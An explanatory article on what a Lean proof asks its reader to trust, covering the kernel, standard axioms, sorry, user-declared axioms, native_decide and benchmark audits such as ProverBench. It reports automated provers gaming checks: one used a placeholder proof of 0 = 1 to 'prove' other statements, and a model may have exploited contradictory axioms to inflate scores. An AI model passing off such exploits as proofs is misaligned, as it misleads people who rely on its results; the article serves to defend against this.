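# Added axioms and enlarged trusted bases in machine-generated proofs

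## What does a Lean proof ask its reader to trust?

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks the proofs mechanically. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, the goal was to combine the trustworthiness of a small checking program with the convenience of heavy automation. The current version, Lean 4, is also a general programming language. Mathematicians use it with Mathlib, a library that its users write and maintain, and engineers use it to prove things about software.

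Language models write Lean proofs that often nobody reads line by line. A proof assistant is meant to make such reading unnecessary. When Lean accepts a theorem, a program called the kernel has checked the finished proof against Lean's logical rules, so a reader who trusts the kernel can ignore where the proof came from. But Lean also has features that let a proof rest on more than this check. A file can declare new axioms, accept the result of a compiled program, and replace the code that such a program runs. These features have legitimate uses, but they can also let a false theorem pass. This matters more when the author is a machine, because the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

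### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In a typed programming language, every piece of data has a type, such as natural number for 3 or string for "abc". Lean's logic, a version of dependent type theory, also treats each statement as a type, whose elements are the proofs of that statement. The notation `t : p` means that t has type p, so when p is a statement, it means that t is a proof of p. Proving p therefore means writing an expression, called a proof term, whose type is p.

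In Lean, the logical connectives correspond to familiar programming constructions. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "p and q", written `p ∧ q`, is a pair, a proof of p followed by a proof of q. One of the first theorems in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* is `p → q → p`, and its proof is the function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the first. Checking a proof is type checking, which compilers also do for ordinary programs, so the kernel handles this theorem exactly as it would handle the definition of a function on numbers that returns the first of its two arguments.

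### One theorem, from source text to kernel

Here is a slightly larger theorem. From "p and q" it derives "q and p":

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements. Everything before `:=` is the claim that for any statements p and q, if there is a proof h of `p ∧ q`, then there is a proof of `q ∧ p`. The lines after `by` are tactics, which are commands that build the proof piece by piece.

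Lean first parses the text into a syntax tree. It then elaborates it, which means that it translates the user's compact notation into the much simpler core language of the logic, filling in whatever the user left implicit. Running the tactics is part of elaboration. `constructor` finds that the goal `q ∧ p` calls for a pair, so it starts the term `And.intro _ _` with two gaps, one for a proof of q and one for a proof of p. The first `exact` fills one gap with the right half of h, the second fills the other with the left half. The outcome is this proof term:

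```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

A user could have typed the proof term directly instead of building it with tactics. In *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 4*, Naskrecki (2026) compares a direct proof and a tactic proof of the same theorem and comments that the tactics build the same term step by step.

The kernel receives the term and the claim, but not the tactics. It works out the term's type from the inside out. Since h has type `p ∧ q`, `And.right h` has type q and `And.left h` has type p, so pairing them in that order gives `q ∧ p`. This matches the claim, so Lean stores `swap` as a theorem. If a buggy tactic had left the halves in their old order, the term would have type `p ∧ q`, which doesn't match the claim, and the user would get an error.

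When the kernel compares two types, it accepts them as matching if they are definitionally equal, even if they are written differently. Roughly, this means that the kernel's calculation rules turn them into the same thing. For example, `2 + 2 = 4` can be proved by the fact that everything equals itself, because the kernel can calculate that both sides are 4.

### Why tactics need no trust and the kernel does

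A tactic may search for hours, call an outside solver or guess, but it must still produce a proof term, and the kernel rejects invalid terms. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, gives the example of aesop, a proof-search library. Aesop's developers built part of its internals on a data type that Lean's logic forbids, and marked it `unsafe` so that Lean would let them run it. This doesn't weaken the proofs that aesop finds, because they are ordinary terms that the kernel checks like any others. The kernel checks proofs written by a language model in the same way.

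Nothing comparable checks the kernel, so if it accepts a bad term, Lean has a false theorem. The usual answer is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Henk Barendregt coined the term in a 1997 article, quoted by the blogger pqnelson, in which he wrote that proofs should be public objects in a formalism so simple that a reasonably simple program can check them, and that one should be able to verify that program by hand. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that the criterion is attractive because someone who absolutely distrusts a proof can write the checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

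Paulson defends a different design for proof assistants, the LCF architecture, which his own system Isabelle follows. The software has a special data type for theorems, and only the rules of inference can create values of that type. It keeps no proof terms, which saves a great deal of memory but leaves a sceptic with no certificate to check elsewhere. Lean keeps the terms, and users can export them to a file for a separate program to read.

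The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the kernel as a small C++ program and mentions independent reimplementations in Rust and in Lean itself. But Floris van Doorn, writing in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) with the caveat that he was no great authority, believed that nobody had tried to make the kernel as small as possible and that its boundary with the rest of Lean is not sharply defined. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents the reimplementation in Lean, says that nobody reported a soundness bug (one that lets the kernel accept a false theorem) in any release of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, with large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and other features, which introduced some soundness bugs.

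More soundness bugs came to light in the summer of 2026. On 22 July the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to the postmortem excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second checker is supposed to help in such cases, and the Rust checker nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit this bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*,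 2026). The August release fixed at least three further soundness problems (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0*, 2026).

Hulin's bug also exposes a gap in the argument about tactics. Exploiting the bug takes a malicious tactic or similar program in the same process as the kernel, and according to the release notes, such a program already had blunter ways to get a bad proof accepted. Readers don't need to trust the term that a tactic produces, but the tactic itself is a running program that can tamper with its surroundings, so ammkrn limits the claim about tactics to proofs that someone exports and checks separately.

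### The standard axioms and sorry

An axiom in Lean is a constant that has a type but no definition. The kernel checks that the type makes sense, then accepts without proof that it has an element. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three standard axioms. `propext` states that two statements that imply each other are equal. `Quot.sound` states that related elements become equal in a quotient, as in arithmetic modulo 7. `Classical.choice` gives an element of any type known to be non-empty. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* interprets it as picking one element from every non-empty type once and for all.

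Together the three imply the law of excluded middle, that every statement is true or false, which is part of the logic mathematicians are used to. `swap` needs none of them, but most larger proofs need some. For example, The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* has a small function that finds the next odd number, and the automatic proof of its correctness uses all three. There is good reason to accept them, because Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when one adds any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", very large infinite sets that set theorists have long studied.

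The same mechanism lets people leave proofs unfinished. When a user writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean gives a warning and the elaborator fills the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies an element of any type. The kernel accepts the theorem because the resulting term type-checks. Lean's editor doesn't show its success mark on a theorem that uses `sorry` directly, but it does on one that relies on an earlier theorem containing `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the dependence by printing the theorem's axiom list, which contains every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly.

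### Two ways to calculate

Many proofs contain a calculation, and Lean can carry one out in two quite different ways. The kernel calculates by reduction. It rewrites a term step by step under the rules of the logic: it replaces a name by its definition, puts an argument into a function, picks the case that applies. Since reduction is already part of type checking, a proof that uses it asks for no extra trust. It can be very slow. (The kernel does have built-in shortcuts for numbers and text, so whoever trusts it also trusts a library for large-number arithmetic.)

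The alternative is to compile the function. Lean's compiler translates it into C, a C compiler turns that into machine code, and the processor runs it. Lean's compiler receives a recursive function much as the programmer wrote it, while the kernel receives a translation that typically replaces the recursion with logical primitives and so also proves that the function terminates. Lean's compiler also discards all proofs, since the program does not need them to run.

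Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* gives an example in which reduction and compiled code behave differently. It uses an axiom to prove that two functions, one returning x and the other 0 + x, are equal. It then uses this equality to convert 0 from a natural number to a natural number, which changes nothing. Reduction gets stuck at the conversion because axioms have no reduction rule, while the compiled code skips the conversion and returns 0. This case is harmless because the compiled code gives the right answer and reduction gives none. The danger is that both could give answers that differ. The kernel doesn't prevent this because it never checks what the compiler produces.

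Most Lean proofs do not depend on the result of running a compiled program. Even when a theorem is about a program, the kernel can check the proof without running that program. Native evaluation is an exception, because a tactic such as `native_decide` runs compiled code and the proof relies on the result without the kernel checking it.

### The trusted base and three ways to enlarge it

The trusted base of a theorem is everything that must be correct, or true, for the accepted theorem to hold. For `swap`, it consists of Lean's logic, the kernel's code, and the hardware and operating system it runs on. A typical Mathlib theorem adds the three standard axioms. Someone who checks a proof only inside Lean, without exporting it, also trusts the elaborator and the other software around the kernel. A file can enlarge the base further in three ways.

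| Feature | What it looks like | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| User-declared axiom | the keyword `axiom` and a statement, with no proof | a claim, which has to be true |
| Native evaluation | `native_decide`, or another tactic that runs compiled code | Lean's compiler and runtime, and the C compiler |
| Compiler override | the attribute `implemented_by` or `extern` on a definition, or `csimp` on a theorem that two functions are equal | replacement code, which has to agree with the definition; only with `csimp` does the kernel check a proof that it does |

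Lean's `implemented_by` and `extern` attributes replace the compiled code for a definition, but the kernel ignores the replacement and computes with the logical definition. If a programmer used `implemented_by` to make compiled addition return 7 for every sum, any proof that the kernel checks by reduction would still be valid. A proof depends on these replacements only if it uses native evaluation, which runs the compiled code. Its reader must then trust every replacement in that code.

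*Count-catcher* (2026), a Lean tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, discloses what a reader must trust to accept its proofs. It lists the kernel, the three standard axioms, and one further axiom for each native evaluation. It also lists the compiler, the runtime with its large-number library, and the faster versions that Lean substitutes for library functions without a proof that they match the originals.

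A bug in trusted software can make a false proof look valid. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a bogus proof of the theorem for which Lean 4.33.1 displays its usual signs of success. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and the kernel was sound. The proof reached that function through native evaluation, which left an extra axiom in the axiom list.

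### Proof and meaning

Even if Lean has a valid proof of the formal statement, with a perfect kernel and an empty axiom list, the statement may not mean what its reader takes it to mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign on natural numbers stand for multiplication, and the second proves `1 + 0 = 0`. Under the new reading this is true, because one times zero is zero, and the proof uses no new axiom or compiled code. Lean's build passes, the axiom list is clean, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

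That is a deliberate trick, but honest authors also get definitions wrong. Paulson thinks the danger is smaller in pure mathematics, where the definitions usually come from the literature, and larger where someone has to model part of the real world. He complains particularly about computer security, where, he writes, people have often set up their models in a dubious way that favours the result they want. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a Lean verification of part of a cryptographic proof system, also acknowledges that its theorem is worth something only if the formal claim has the intended interpretation.

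The kernel checks terms against types, so it can't detect whether a statement means what was intended. A reader in doubt has to go through the statement and every definition it refers to. The Lean Language Reference advises particular care with custom notation and type classes, the mechanism Rute used to give the plus sign its new meaning.

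## What does a theorem mean when its proof declares a new axiom?

Even when a theorem's statement means exactly what its reader wants, its proof may rest on a claim that the author simply assumed. In Lean, an author makes such an assumption with the keyword `axiom`, followed by a name and a type:

```lean
axiom sub_then_add (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

Every later proof in the file, and in any file that imports it, can use `sub_then_add`. As with the standard axioms, the kernel checks only that the axiom's type is well formed. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others.

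An axiom's type doesn't have to be a statement. The manual's example `axiom Nat.otherZero : Nat` adds a natural number without specifying which one. This is logically harmless, since natural numbers already exist. But reduction gets stuck on this constant, as on any axiom, and the compiler doesn't produce code for a function that returns it. When the type is a statement, the axiom counts as a proof of that statement, even if the statement is false.

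### If A, then T

Suppose the proof of a theorem T uses an axiom A. Anyone can remove the axiom by adding a variable h of type A at the front of the proof and putting h wherever the proof used the axiom. The result is a function from proofs of A to proofs of T, which is a proof of "A implies T". The kernel has checked only this implication, and its usefulness depends on A.

In the worst case, A is T itself. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. With Mathlib, one can define this statement, assume it under another name, and then "prove" it:

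```lean
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n

axiom key_lemma : Goldbach

theorem goldbach : Goldbach := key_lemma
```

Lean accepts this, but the kernel has only confirmed that Goldbach's conjecture implies itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls this "axiom injection". The paper audits Lean benchmarks, which are collections of formal problems for testing automated provers, and points out that if a problem's context contains an axiom stating P, any solver can prove P by citing it. The axiom is easy to spot in a file this short, but in a longer one it could have a technical name and a type that the reader recognizes as the goal only after unfolding several definitions.

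An axiom can also be false in a way that Lean can refute. `sub_then_add` looks like school algebra, and it is true for integers. But natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean sets 0 - 1 to 0. For n = 0, the axiom therefore says that 0 + 1 = 0, or 1 = 0. Lean can disprove this by calculation, which gives a proof of `False`:

```lean
theorem oops : False := absurd (sub_then_add 0) (by decide)
```

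`absurd` combines a proof of a statement with a proof of its negation, and `decide` supplies the negation by letting the kernel calculate. Any statement follows from `False`, so the false axiom in the manual can prove 2 = 5. The same method proves Goldbach's conjecture and also its negation. "If A, then T" is still correct, but it's worthless because "if A, then not T" is correct too. Adding the condition that n isn't 0 fixes the claim, which is then an ordinary theorem that needs no axiom.

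These mistakes are easy to make. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a statement that defines P as t² - 12t + 180 for a natural number t and claims that P is 160 exactly when t is 2. On paper, t = 2 gives 4 - 24 + 180 = 160, but in Lean 4 - 24 is 0 for natural numbers, so P is 180. Their automatic checkers flagged 796 subtractions of natural numbers where they couldn't rule out that the second number was larger than the first. Some of these will be harmless, but in each case the formal statement may differ from the intended one.

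Some axioms are reasonable on their own but contradict the standard ones. The manual's example is parametricity, a principle from the theory of programming languages that is useful in languages that support it. Suppose a function f accepts a list with elements of any type and returns a list of the same type. If f can't inspect the type, it can only drop, repeat or reorder elements, so converting the elements before applying f should give the same result as converting them afterward. But Lean's standard axioms imply the law of excluded middle, which allows one to define an f that violates parametricity by returning the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returning the list unchanged.

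Suppose we have a list with one element of some other type, and we convert that element to the number 42. If we convert it before applying f, then f receives a list of natural numbers and returns the empty list. If we apply f first, it leaves the list unchanged, and the conversion then gives a list containing 42. An axiom asserting parametricity would imply that these two results are equal, so we could use it to prove `False`.

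An axiom that never leads to a contradiction may still be false. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is the usual example of a statement that the standard rules of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If Lean's logic is consistent, one file can assume the hypothesis and another can assume its negation without either file containing a contradiction. The two assumptions can't both be true, and a project that imports both files can prove `False`. This is why the manual says that a proof deserves trust only to the extent that its axioms are both true and consistent with one another.

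If A is true but unproved in Lean, T is also true. But Lean has checked only that A implies T, so the reader's confidence in A has to come from somewhere else, such as a published proof.

### When an assumption is legitimate

People have good reasons to assume a statement without proof in Lean. The manual recommends axioms for exploring the consequences of an idea before spending time proving it. A person or an automated prover working on a long proof might assume a difficult lemma, check that the main argument works, and return to the lemma later. Using `sorry` instead is safer, because Lean prints a warning for `sorry` but not for an `axiom` declaration.

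A finished proof may also depend on a published result that nobody has formalised. By December 2025, amateurs, mathematicians and AI systems were increasingly presenting Lean proofs of open problems. That month, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) proposed that the Lean community write guidance for them. Rute wouldn't rule out axioms completely and could imagine a proof that isolates, as an axiom, an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean. But he warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

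Each axiom gives the reader more work, though the factor of two is a figure of speech. The reader must check whether the published result is correct, whether the formal version keeps all of its conditions, and whether it is compatible with the other axioms in the file. The subtraction example shows that losing one small condition can make everything provable. Mathlib avoids the problem by not accepting new axioms. Yury Kudryashov wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that the project would definitely decline a contribution containing an `axiom` command, although he acknowledged someone could sneak an axiom in by other means.

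The mathematician Terence Tao gave a similar warning about AI-generated proofs shortly before the organisers of First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems, published their solutions. He expected many AI-generated claims to have solved the problems. Tao thinks a Lean proof can provide extremely high confidence when people use Lean correctly. But if an AI produced the proof without supervision from a Lean expert, he wrote, a supposed "Lean certificate" can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". For example, the proof might add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious metaprogramming (code that manipulates Lean itself), or the formal statement might contain a subtle error.

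Authors can usually avoid the axiom by putting the assumption into the theorem's statement. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. One can subtract 3, which leaves an even number greater than 2, and the conjecture writes that number as a sum of two primes. In Lean, the statement of this theorem would start like this:

```lean
theorem three_primes (h : Goldbach) (n : ℕ) (h5 : 5 < n) (hodd : Odd n) :
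    ∃ p q r : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime ∧ p + q + r = n
```

The assumption is now the hypothesis h. Anyone who uses `three_primes` must supply a proof of Goldbach's conjecture or add the same hypothesis to their own theorem. With an axiom, later theorems could depend on the conjecture without mentioning it in their statements. The hypothesis is also available only inside this theorem, while an automated prover could use an axiom anywhere later in the file.

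This form requires a definition of the conjecture, such as `Goldbach` above, which names the claim without asserting it. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers suggested that Mathlib include such definitions for a few of the best-known conjectures and for those that mathematicians use to prove conditional results.

A hypothesis can also be false, and then the theorem is true but never applies. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word, and N is the smallest number of places the word can be shifted without changing it. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N have this property. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from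 them. An axiom list can't reveal this mistake because the proof needs no additional axiom.

One protection is to show that the hypothesis can hold. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) does this for a theorem about players who commit to cooperating. The theorem assumes that an outside party reports the players' intentions truthfully. The Lean code states this as an explicit condition instead of an axiom, and includes one example that meets the condition and another that violates it. The first proves that the condition isn't contradictory, and the second proves that it isn't always true.

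### The axioms in ProverBench

In April 2025 the AI company DeepSeek released ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, with its theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Fifteen of the problems come from a mathematics competition and the rest from textbooks and tutorials. When Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, asked what quality control DeepSeek had done, other Lean users began to read the problems. Alex Meiburg found that roughly a third of the dataset contained the keyword `axiom`.

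One of the problems he posted is about a function T that takes a pair of integers to an integer and respects addition. Given that T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = -5, one has to prove that T(x, y) = 3x - 5y. This is easy and true. But the Lean file stated the two given values as axioms:

```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5
```

Lean adds the T from the first line as a parameter to each later declaration that mentions it, though the line looks as if it fixes one function for the rest of the file. Under `T10`, therefore, *every* such function has the value 3 at (1, 0). The function that is 0 everywhere also respects addition, so the axiom implies that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser used this function to derive `False` in one line. From `False`, a solver can prove the intended formula, or any other, without doing the problem.

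With explicit hypotheses, the mistake disappears:

```lean
theorem T_expression (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
    (h1 : T (1, 0) = 3) (h2 : T (0, 1) = -5) (x y : ℤ) :
    T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y
```

Here h1 and h2 are about the same T as the conclusion. The theorem doesn't apply to the zero function, because that function doesn't satisfy h1.

Thomas Zhu noticed that other axioms in DeepSeek's ProverBench came from problems with several parts. The dataset stated part (a) as a theorem in one problem, and then as an axiom in the problem that asked for part (b). If part (a) is true, the axiom is only a hint. Sabbir Rahman replied that the axiom was still unnecessary, since DeepSeek could have added part (a) as a hypothesis.

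A year later, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their automatic checkers on 13 released variants of five benchmarks. These variants contain 10,318 problems, although many are copies or corrected versions of one another. A checker named "Unsound Axiom" produced 199 findings, all in ProverBench. According to the paper, it flags both `axiom` declarations and uses of `sorry`, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 199 findings were of each kind.

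The 199 findings are almost certainly `axiom` declarations. In a more detailed list, the paper describes the checker as looking for user-defined axioms that assert a statement. The other benchmarks also use `sorry` for missing proofs, so if the checker had counted `sorry` in this category, it would have reported many findings for them, but it reported none. Meiburg's estimate of a third also fits, since a third of the 325 problems is about 108, and 199 findings would then mean roughly two axioms per affected problem, as in the problem about T.

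The checker doesn't test whether the axioms are false, although its name suggests that they are. The paper's example is an axiom stating that if a > -1, then -a/(1 + a) > -1. This is true for real numbers, since adding 1 to the left side gives 1/(1 + a), which is positive. So the 199 findings are assumptions, and an unknown share of them lead to a contradiction.

It is also unclear how much these axioms affected anyone's results. Rute pointed out that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" problems by exploiting contradictory axioms, which would have inflated its score, but he raised this only as a possibility. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how a different defect changes scores, using 20 problems from four datasets whose statements were impossible to prove. Two provers solved none of the original problems. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other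 solved two. Contradictory axioms would raise scores instead of lowering them, because they make a problem trivial.

### Stating a problem without assuming it

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors ban axioms from problem files and from every file they import. Each problem should instead be a definition of a statement, like `Goldbach` above, so that a solver has no axiom to cite.

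They also advise against the common practice of writing a problem as a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning, but later proofs can still use such a theorem like any other. In *Is a `definition_wanted` keyword possible?*, Tao (2024) reported that someone working on a project to formalise a theorem in additive combinatorics had left a placeholder theorem stating 0 = 1, with `sorry` as its proof. An automated prover found it and used it to "prove" several other statements. A search for usable theorems will naturally turn up one that proves everything, so this can happen without any intent to cheat.

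The remedy in that project was the command `proof_wanted`, which the audit recommends for benchmarks too:

```lean
proof_wanted goldbach : Goldbach
```

The command comes from Batteries, which extends Lean's standard library. Lean checks that the statement is well formed and that all its names exist. It turns the statement into an axiom while processing it, then removes the axiom, so later proofs can't use it.

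The documentation of another version of Batteries describes a different mechanism, in which Lean keeps a placeholder of type `ProofWanted Goldbach`. The placeholder records that someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Other files and tools can find it but can't use it as a theorem. A later `proof_wanted` statement can refer to an earlier one in special brackets, and Lean converts each reference into an explicit hypothesis, so any dependence on the earlier problem appears in the later problem's type. This would suit the multi-part problems in ProverBench.

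`proof_wanted` protects the problem file but does not restrict the solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it also prevents the use of `native_decide`, because `proof_wanted` never constructs a proof. This is true of the problem file, but a prover that attempts the problem has to write its own theorem and proof, and that proof can call `native_decide` or declare a new axiom. Whoever scores the attempt must therefore inspect the submitted proof's axioms and compare the theorem's statement with the original.

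### Assumptions in other systems

Other proof assistants have the same feature and differ mainly in how they report assumptions. In Rocq, formerly called Coq, `Axiom` works like Lean's `axiom`, and the command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. If a user ends a proof with `Admitted`, Rocq turns the theorem itself into an axiom, so the list shows which theorem lacks a proof, whereas Lean's list shows `sorryAx` for any unfinished proof.

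Agda users declare axioms with the keyword `postulate`. The `--safe` option makes Agda reject any module that contains a postulate or imports a module that isn't safe. It also forbids several other features that could make the logic inconsistent. Agda doesn't have the law of excluded middle built in, so an author who needs it in safe mode has to make it an explicit hypothesis. Most Lean theorems get it from Lean's standard axioms.

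Dafny and Verus verify a program by translating it and its specification into logical formulas for an automatic solver. A programmer can add an assumption in the middle of the code. In Dafny, `assume P` makes the verifier treat P as true from that point on. After `assume false`, every check on the same path succeeds, for the same reason that a false axiom proves everything in Lean. The attribute `{:axiom}` marks an assumption as deliberate, and Dafny warns about an `assume` statement without it. Programmers can also put the attribute on a lemma that has no proof, and Dafny then accepts the lemma's conclusion. The command `dafny audit` reports the assumptions in a program.

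Verus, which verifies Rust programs, has a similar `assume`, and the option `--no-cheating` makes using it an error. Marking a function with the attribute `external_body` makes Verus skip the function's code and assume that it satisfies its contract, meaning the conditions the function requires and the results it guarantees. Programmers need this for code that Verus can't analyse, such as calls to the operating system. If the code doesn't satisfy the contract, Verus will still rely on the contract when it verifies every function that calls this one.

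## How does native_decide turn a program's output into a proof?

Lean accepts a user-declared axiom without evidence that it is true. In current versions of Lean, the `native_decide` tactic also adds an axiom to the proof, but only after it runs a program and the program returns true. The strength of this evidence depends on which program Lean runs and how the result relates to the claim.

### Decidable propositions

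A proposition (Lean's usual word for a statement) is decidable if it comes with a program that returns either `isTrue` with a proof of the proposition or `isFalse` with a proof that it is false. For `3 = 5`, the program compares the two numbers and returns `isFalse` with a proof that they differ.

Lean's library contains such programs for basic statements and ways to combine them, such as building a program for `p ∧ q` from one for `p` and one for `q`. Lean can therefore usually assemble the program for a finite claim by itself. The claim that every even number from 4 to 1,000 is a sum of two primes is decidable because a program can try all the cases. Nobody knows how to write such a program for Goldbach's conjecture, which covers infinitely many numbers.

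The function `decide` keeps the program's answer, `true` or `false`, and drops the proof. A library theorem, `of_decide_eq_true`, states that `p` holds if `decide p` equals `true`. The kernel has checked this theorem, so to prove `p` it's enough to show that the program returns `true`. Lean has three tactics for showing this: `decide`, `decide +kernel` and `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`.

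### One claim, three evaluations

Clune (2025), in *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems*, gives a claim with 32,768 cases:

```lean
example : ∀ n : Nat, n < 2^15 → n >>> 15 = 0 := by
  decide +native
```

The expression `n >>> 15` removes the last 15 binary digits of n. A number below 2^15 has at most 15 binary digits, so the result is 0.

Lean's program for "every n below b" is recursive. If b is 0, there is nothing to check. If b is k + 1, the program first settles the claim for all numbers below k, then checks k and joins the two proofs. For b = 32,768, it calls itself on 32,767, and so on down to 0. It checks the numbers in increasing order from 0 as these calls return.

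With plain `decide`, the elaborator does this calculation by reduction. If the result is `isTrue`, the tactic produces the proof term `of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)`. `Eq.refl true` proves that `true = true`, but the kernel needs a proof that `decide p = true`, so it repeats the whole calculation by reducing `decide p` to check whether the result is `true`.

`decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's calculation, and the kernel reduces the program once. It can also succeed where plain `decide` fails, because the elaborator won't unfold definitions that library authors have marked as irreducible, but the kernel ignores those marks. Both versions give the kernel an ordinary proof to check, so neither enlarges the trusted base.

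Checking the claim about shifts by reduction takes a lot of computation. The kernel's built-in arithmetic computes a single shift quickly, but for every number the kernel also has to unfold the recursive definition, choose a branch and substitute values. The calls are nested, so the first can't finish until the other 32,768 have. Lean limits how deep a calculation may go, and a claim of this size is likely to exceed the default limit. Before Lean 4.33, the kernel's limit was the size of the processor's call stack, so it varied between platforms and builds. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel now uses the same adjustable setting as the elaborator, `maxRecDepth`.

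`native_decide` compiles the program and runs it as machine code, which does the same work much faster. But it still runs the program Lean assembled, with all its nested calls. Clune found that the proof for 2^15 took longer than expected, and that the same claim for 2^20, with about a million cases, overflowed the stack. An ordinary loop over those million numbers finished very quickly. Clune wrote a tactic that replaces Lean's recursive program with a pass along a list of the numbers. A theorem proved in Lean guarantees that this pass returns true only if the claim holds for every number on the list. With the new program, native evaluation handled both claims with minimal delay.

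### Where reduction gets stuck

Sometimes reduction stops before it reaches `isTrue` or `isFalse`, and more time or memory won't help. A common cause is well-founded recursion, where Lean accepts a recursive function because of a proof that some quantity gets smaller with every call. To evaluate the function, reduction has to work through that proof, which may not be possible. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.9.0* (2024) records that Lean marks such functions as irreducible by default, because unfolding them takes a lot of computation and often doesn't help.

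The library function `Fin.foldl` had this problem until Lean 4.33. `decide` couldn't prove that adding the numbers from 0 to 7 with it gives 28, though the same proof worked with the nearly identical `Fin.foldr`. The developers had to change how Lean treats the inner loop of `Fin.foldl`.

Using tactics to write the decision program can cause a similar problem, because `rw` and `simp` insert conversions along an equation, and reduction can get stuck on these. If the program comes from the axiom `Classical.choice`, which implies that every proposition is decidable in principle, reduction stops at the axiom without reaching an answer.

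Native evaluation avoids the first two problems because the compiler keeps the original recursion and discards proofs, but it can't avoid the third because an axiom has no code to run.

| Tactic | What carries out the calculation | How many times | Addition to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | the elaborator, then the kernel | twice | none |
| `decide +kernel` | the kernel | once | none |
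| `native_decide` | compiled code | once | compiler, runtime and compiler overrides |

The compiler also discards the proof inside `isTrue`. Under reduction, a decision program can't return `isTrue` without a proof of p, so a programming mistake can't make the kernel accept a wrong answer. The compiled program returns only `true`, without a proof. Lean therefore needs a way to turn this value back into a proof, and the developers changed the method in 2026.

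### Up to Lean 4.28, the kernel ran the program

In the old design, the proof of the shift claim looked roughly like this:

```lean
def shiftCheck : Bool := decide (∀ n : Nat, n < 2^15 → n >>> 15 = 0)

theorem shift15 : ∀ n : Nat, n < 2^15 → n >>> 15 = 0 :=
  of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool shiftCheck true rfl)
```

The proof depends on a special function, `Lean.reduceBool`, that takes a truth value and returns a truth value. The kernel can't unfold its definition. Instead, the kernel has a rule for this one function: when it has to reduce `Lean.reduceBool shiftCheck`, it calls the compiled code of `shiftCheck` and puts the result in place of the expression. The proof then goes through in these steps:

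1. The tactic defines `shiftCheck` and has Lean compile it.
2. It offers `rfl`, the proof that a thing equals itself, as a proof of `Lean.reduceBool shiftCheck = true`.
3. The kernel runs the compiled code, gets `true`, and accepts the `rfl` because both sides are now `true`.
4. The axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` turns this into `shiftCheck = true`.
5. `of_decide_eq_true` turns that into the claim.

The axiom in step 4 states that for any truth values a and b, if `Lean.reduceBool a = b`, then `a = b`. This is mathematically trivial, since `Lean.reduceBool` is supposed to return its argument unchanged. The risk comes from step 3, where the kernel accepts a result that it has not derived from the logical definition.

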